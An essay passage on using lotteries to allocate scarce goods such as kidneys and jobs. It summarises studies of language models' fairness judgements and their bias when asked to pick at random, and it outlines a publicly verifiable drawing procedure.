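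Jain and colleagues argue that ordinary human inconsistency is no substitute for a lottery, because judges who often disagree about the same case may still make mistakes that fall mostly on the same groups. They also wouldn't randomise criminal verdicts, because a court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, without comparing defendants' claims.

### Language models and kidney patients

A scoring program produces numbers that an institution can use in a draw, but a language model asked which of two patients should get a kidney can simply name one. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, John Dickerson and three co-authors compared the choices of nine models with those of people in earlier studies. In one test, the two patients differed in age, drinking habits or the number of people who depended on them. Models mostly agreed with people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but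 often disagreed about dependants. When one patient was younger and the other drank less, people tended to choose the younger patient, while many models chose the lighter drinker.

The models' choices were also much more uniform than people's. People chose the less popular patient 17 per cent of the time, and the models between 0.2 and 6 per cent. The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in most kinds of case, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but much less than people. Replacing the coin flip with "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference.

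The researchers also fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 decisions, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten further decisions by each person. With the coin-flip option included, the best model's accuracy rose from 45 to 66 per cent, about the same as a small neural network fitted to the same data. The models never flipped a coin before this training and often did afterwards. But more than 60 per cent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they didn't flip a coin in more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had.

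This may be partly because people are inconsistent about hard cases too. Even so, a hospital could not rely on such a model to recognise a tie. It would do better to define a tie in its own rules, for instance as a difference in score smaller than the margin of error.

### Newer models that prefer to draw lots

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), by three of the same four researchers, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found nearly the opposite. Two patients need a kidney and are identical except that one used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs, which may have damaged that patient's kidneys. A doctor expects both to do equally well after a transplant. The models chose to "decide randomly" in 82.6 per cent of trials. Among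 people who had answered the same question in an earlier study, 67.6 per cent gave the kidney to the patient without that history.

In a related test, the models rated patients like the other one almost exactly as responsible for their own behaviour as people did, at 4.43 on a five-point scale compared with 4.42. But the models agreed more strongly that it was unfair to let the behaviour decide who got the kidney, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people. They were also more lenient than people when the patient could not have known the risk.

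Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study to how the patients differed. Age and general health are common grounds for choosing, so the older models had a basis for their choices. In the newer test, the patients differed only in a way that most models did not use. The wording of the options had a limited effect. In a smaller set of models, 79 per cent of answers were "decide randomly" when that was the option, compared with 74 per cent for "flip a coin" and 59 per cent for "decline to choose". Random choices fell from 83 to 64 per cent when the researchers asked each question without the earlier questions and answers.

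Neither the people nor the models are obviously right. A lottery is fair if past smoking does not weaken a patient's claim, since the two claims are then equal, but it wrongs the patient who never smoked if it does. A hospital should decide for itself whether past smoking counts and publish its answer. Otherwise its policy will depend on which model it buys, and perhaps on what else a doctor asked in the same conversation.

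More capable models do not seem to be getting closer to people's views of fairness in general. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they would accept a given share of some treasure, using questions that 150 people had already answered. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model they tested, matched the person's answer 61 per cent of the time, while a much smaller and older model matched it 67 per cent. Fine-tuning mainly taught models to imitate the most common answer. Dividing treasure differs from choosing between patients, but in both cases an institution that wants a model to apply its own view of fairness has the same reason to write that view down.

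### Whether chance removes the moral choice

Alexei Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher, recommends lotteries for another reason. In *Randomness*, an interview published by the telecoms company Orange, he considers a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. The public could vote on whom it should spare, or its designers could write a function that scores the possible outcomes. Grinbaum thinks neither method would be ethically flawless, because conflicts between human lives involve more than comparing a 7 with a 4. Since the harm is unavoidable, he would have the car choose at random. He sees this as "removing the machine from the field of ethical judgement", so that good and bad remain human concepts.

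Grinbaum illustrates this with a story from the Bible. Joshua draws lots to find out who has taken forbidden plunder, and the lot falls on a man named Achan. Achan objects, but confesses when Joshua tells him that the tribes will also divide their land by lot. In Grinbaum's reading, Achan sees that the people's trust in the procedure matters more than his own life. The story is a poor analogy for a lottery between claimants, because Joshua used the lot to find a guilty man and it could have picked an innocent one, whereas neither result is wrong when two people have equal claims.

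Some philosophers hold that it is wrong to settle a serious dilemma by chance. When someone has two obligations and can meet only one, the unmet obligation remains, and the choice shows what kind of person they are. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi at a concentration camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. Tossing a coin would not spare her the guilt and might look like a refusal to take the choice seriously. A machine could not take her place, because it would feel no guilt and could not answer for what it did.

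This is convincing for a mother, whose relationship with each child is part of what she has to consider. It is less convincing for the transplant coordinator, who should not let her feelings about A or B affect the result. She can toss the coin and still recognise that the loser's claim remains, for example by making sure the hospital considers that patient first for the next suitable kidney.

Designers who choose a lottery still make a moral choice. Frédéric Serval, the data analyst who interviews Grinbaum, points out that a person always defines the function that a machine optimises. A person also decides who enters a lottery and with what odds. If a car must hit either one pedestrian or five, a designer who programs a coin toss accepts two extra deaths on average, as in Taurek's case, to give everyone an equal chance. The toss protects people from favouritism because the designer doesn't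 choose the victim, but the designer still has to defend the odds.

Serval also objects that computers produce only pseudo-random numbers, which come from a fixed calculation. Grinbaum replies that the choice only has to appear random to the machine's users. This resembles Saunders's view that a lottery is fair if the claimants have no good reason to expect one result over another. Grinbaum's standard is too weak for an institution that has to show it was impartial, because people can believe a choice is random when it is heavily biased.

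### Why a model's own pick is not a fair draw

Language models often favour one option when asked to choose at random. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to pick one of three options at random, with chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Over 200 separate requests, it picked the first option 98 per cent of the time, the second 2 per cent and the third 1 per cent, after rounding. Asked to toss a coin, it answered "heads" 85 per cent of the time. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of its answers.

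The example of the three applicants uses the same odds. If each employer asked such a model to run the weighted draw, the third applicant's chance of any one place would fall from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. The systemic exclusion rate would be about 64 per cent, nearly as high as with ranking, although all three employers would believe they had held a lottery.

A manager could easily miss the problem, because the same model can describe the odds accurately. GPT-4o came close to the right proportions when asked to state the chances or to write out a long list of draws. Jang and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions makes the problem worse. In all three families of smaller models they compared, the version with this training drew less accurately than the version without it. Telling the model about its bias did not help much. Asking it to reason step by step did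 not help much either, because the random number it picked along the way was biased too.

Models newer than GPT-4o have similar trouble. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 patterns of random numbers. When asked for one number at a time, ten of the models failed on every pattern, even a simple draw with a 70 per cent chance of one result. Some of the patterns were obscure, and a model can fail such a test with a fairly small bias, but other results were plainly bad. When asked for exam questions with the right answer placed at random among four positions, one model put it third 55 per cent of the time and first less than 5 per cent of the time.

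The bias can also depend on the language of the request. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models gave nearly even results for a coin toss in one language and almost always gave the same answer in another. A hospital that had tested its model in English could therefore still run an unfair draw for a doctor who wrote to it in Chinese. The failure does not affect every random task, since most models did well at inventing random four-digit PINs.

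Researchers have tried to improve the models' own random draws. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes a string of random characters and then calculates its choice from them. Like the manager, an institution can avoid the problem by having the model call an ordinary random number generator.

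Even when an AI system draws lots with a random number generator, someone has to check the seed, the starting number from which the generator calculates all the others. The same seed always produces the same sequence. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that strong models can produce fairly good random numbers with a tool, or by working through a generator's steps themselves, but do not take a fresh seed from the computer's clock unless told to. Another part of the system may also have fixed the seed. If the generator restarts from the same seed for every case, the same position on the list will win every time.

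### Making a draw checkable

A fair random number generator is not enough if nobody outside the institution can tell how it was used. Suppose an employer draws among the three applicants in private and draws again whenever the third one wins. If it accepts the second result, the third applicant's chance falls from 20 per cent to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. Nobody could detect this from the record of the final draw, because each draw was itself fair.

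To prevent this, the institution should fix everything except the random number in advance:

1. It lists the claimants, under code numbers if their names are private, and gives each a range that matches their chance. The first applicant gets 00 to 49, the second 50 to 79 and the third 80 to 99.
2. It gives the list to the claimants or an outside auditor before anyone can know the number.
3. It names a source that it does not control, such as digits that a state lottery will draw on television that evening, or two ten-sided dice that the auditor will throw.
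4. It applies the number once and keeps a record. If it has to cancel a draw, it records the reason before the number comes out.

If the number is 63, the second applicant wins, and anyone with the list can confirm it. For a large draw, the public number can seed a published program. A pseudo-random sequence comes out the same on a colleague's computer, which Serval considers a flaw, but here it lets the colleague repeat the draw and check the winners. Grinbaum values chance partly for its opacity, but an institution needs a number that is unpredictable before the draw and that anyone can check later.

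A language model can still help by reading the files, drafting the list and explaining the result to the loser. It should not choose the number or be able to change the list once the number is known.

Institutions that use the same public number must also take care in how they apply it. If all three employers apply 63 to the same list, the second applicant wins all three places. Whatever the number, one applicant wins everything, so the exclusion rate is back at 67 per cent. Using separate numbers lowers the average to 33 per cent, but the employers can do better by adjusting a shared number. The first uses it unchanged, the second adds 33 and the third adds 67, and each subtracts 100 if the total exceeds 99. With 63, they get 63, 96 and 30, so each applicant wins one place.

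Each employer still gives the applicants chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, so this method is no less accurate than separate draws. But the first applicant now always wins something, the second gets nothing only 10 per cent of the time, and the third 40 per cent of the time. The average exclusion rate is

(0 + 0.1 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.17

Branches of one public service could easily arrange this, while rival companies would have less reason to cooperate.

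Verifying the draw does not show applicants whether their claims were scored correctly. The third applicant can confirm that the number drawn was 63 and that it fell outside 80 to 99, and still not know why the program gave them a claim of 0.2. The institution should therefore let applicants see and challenge their scores before it fixes the list, because any later correction would change everyone else's odds.
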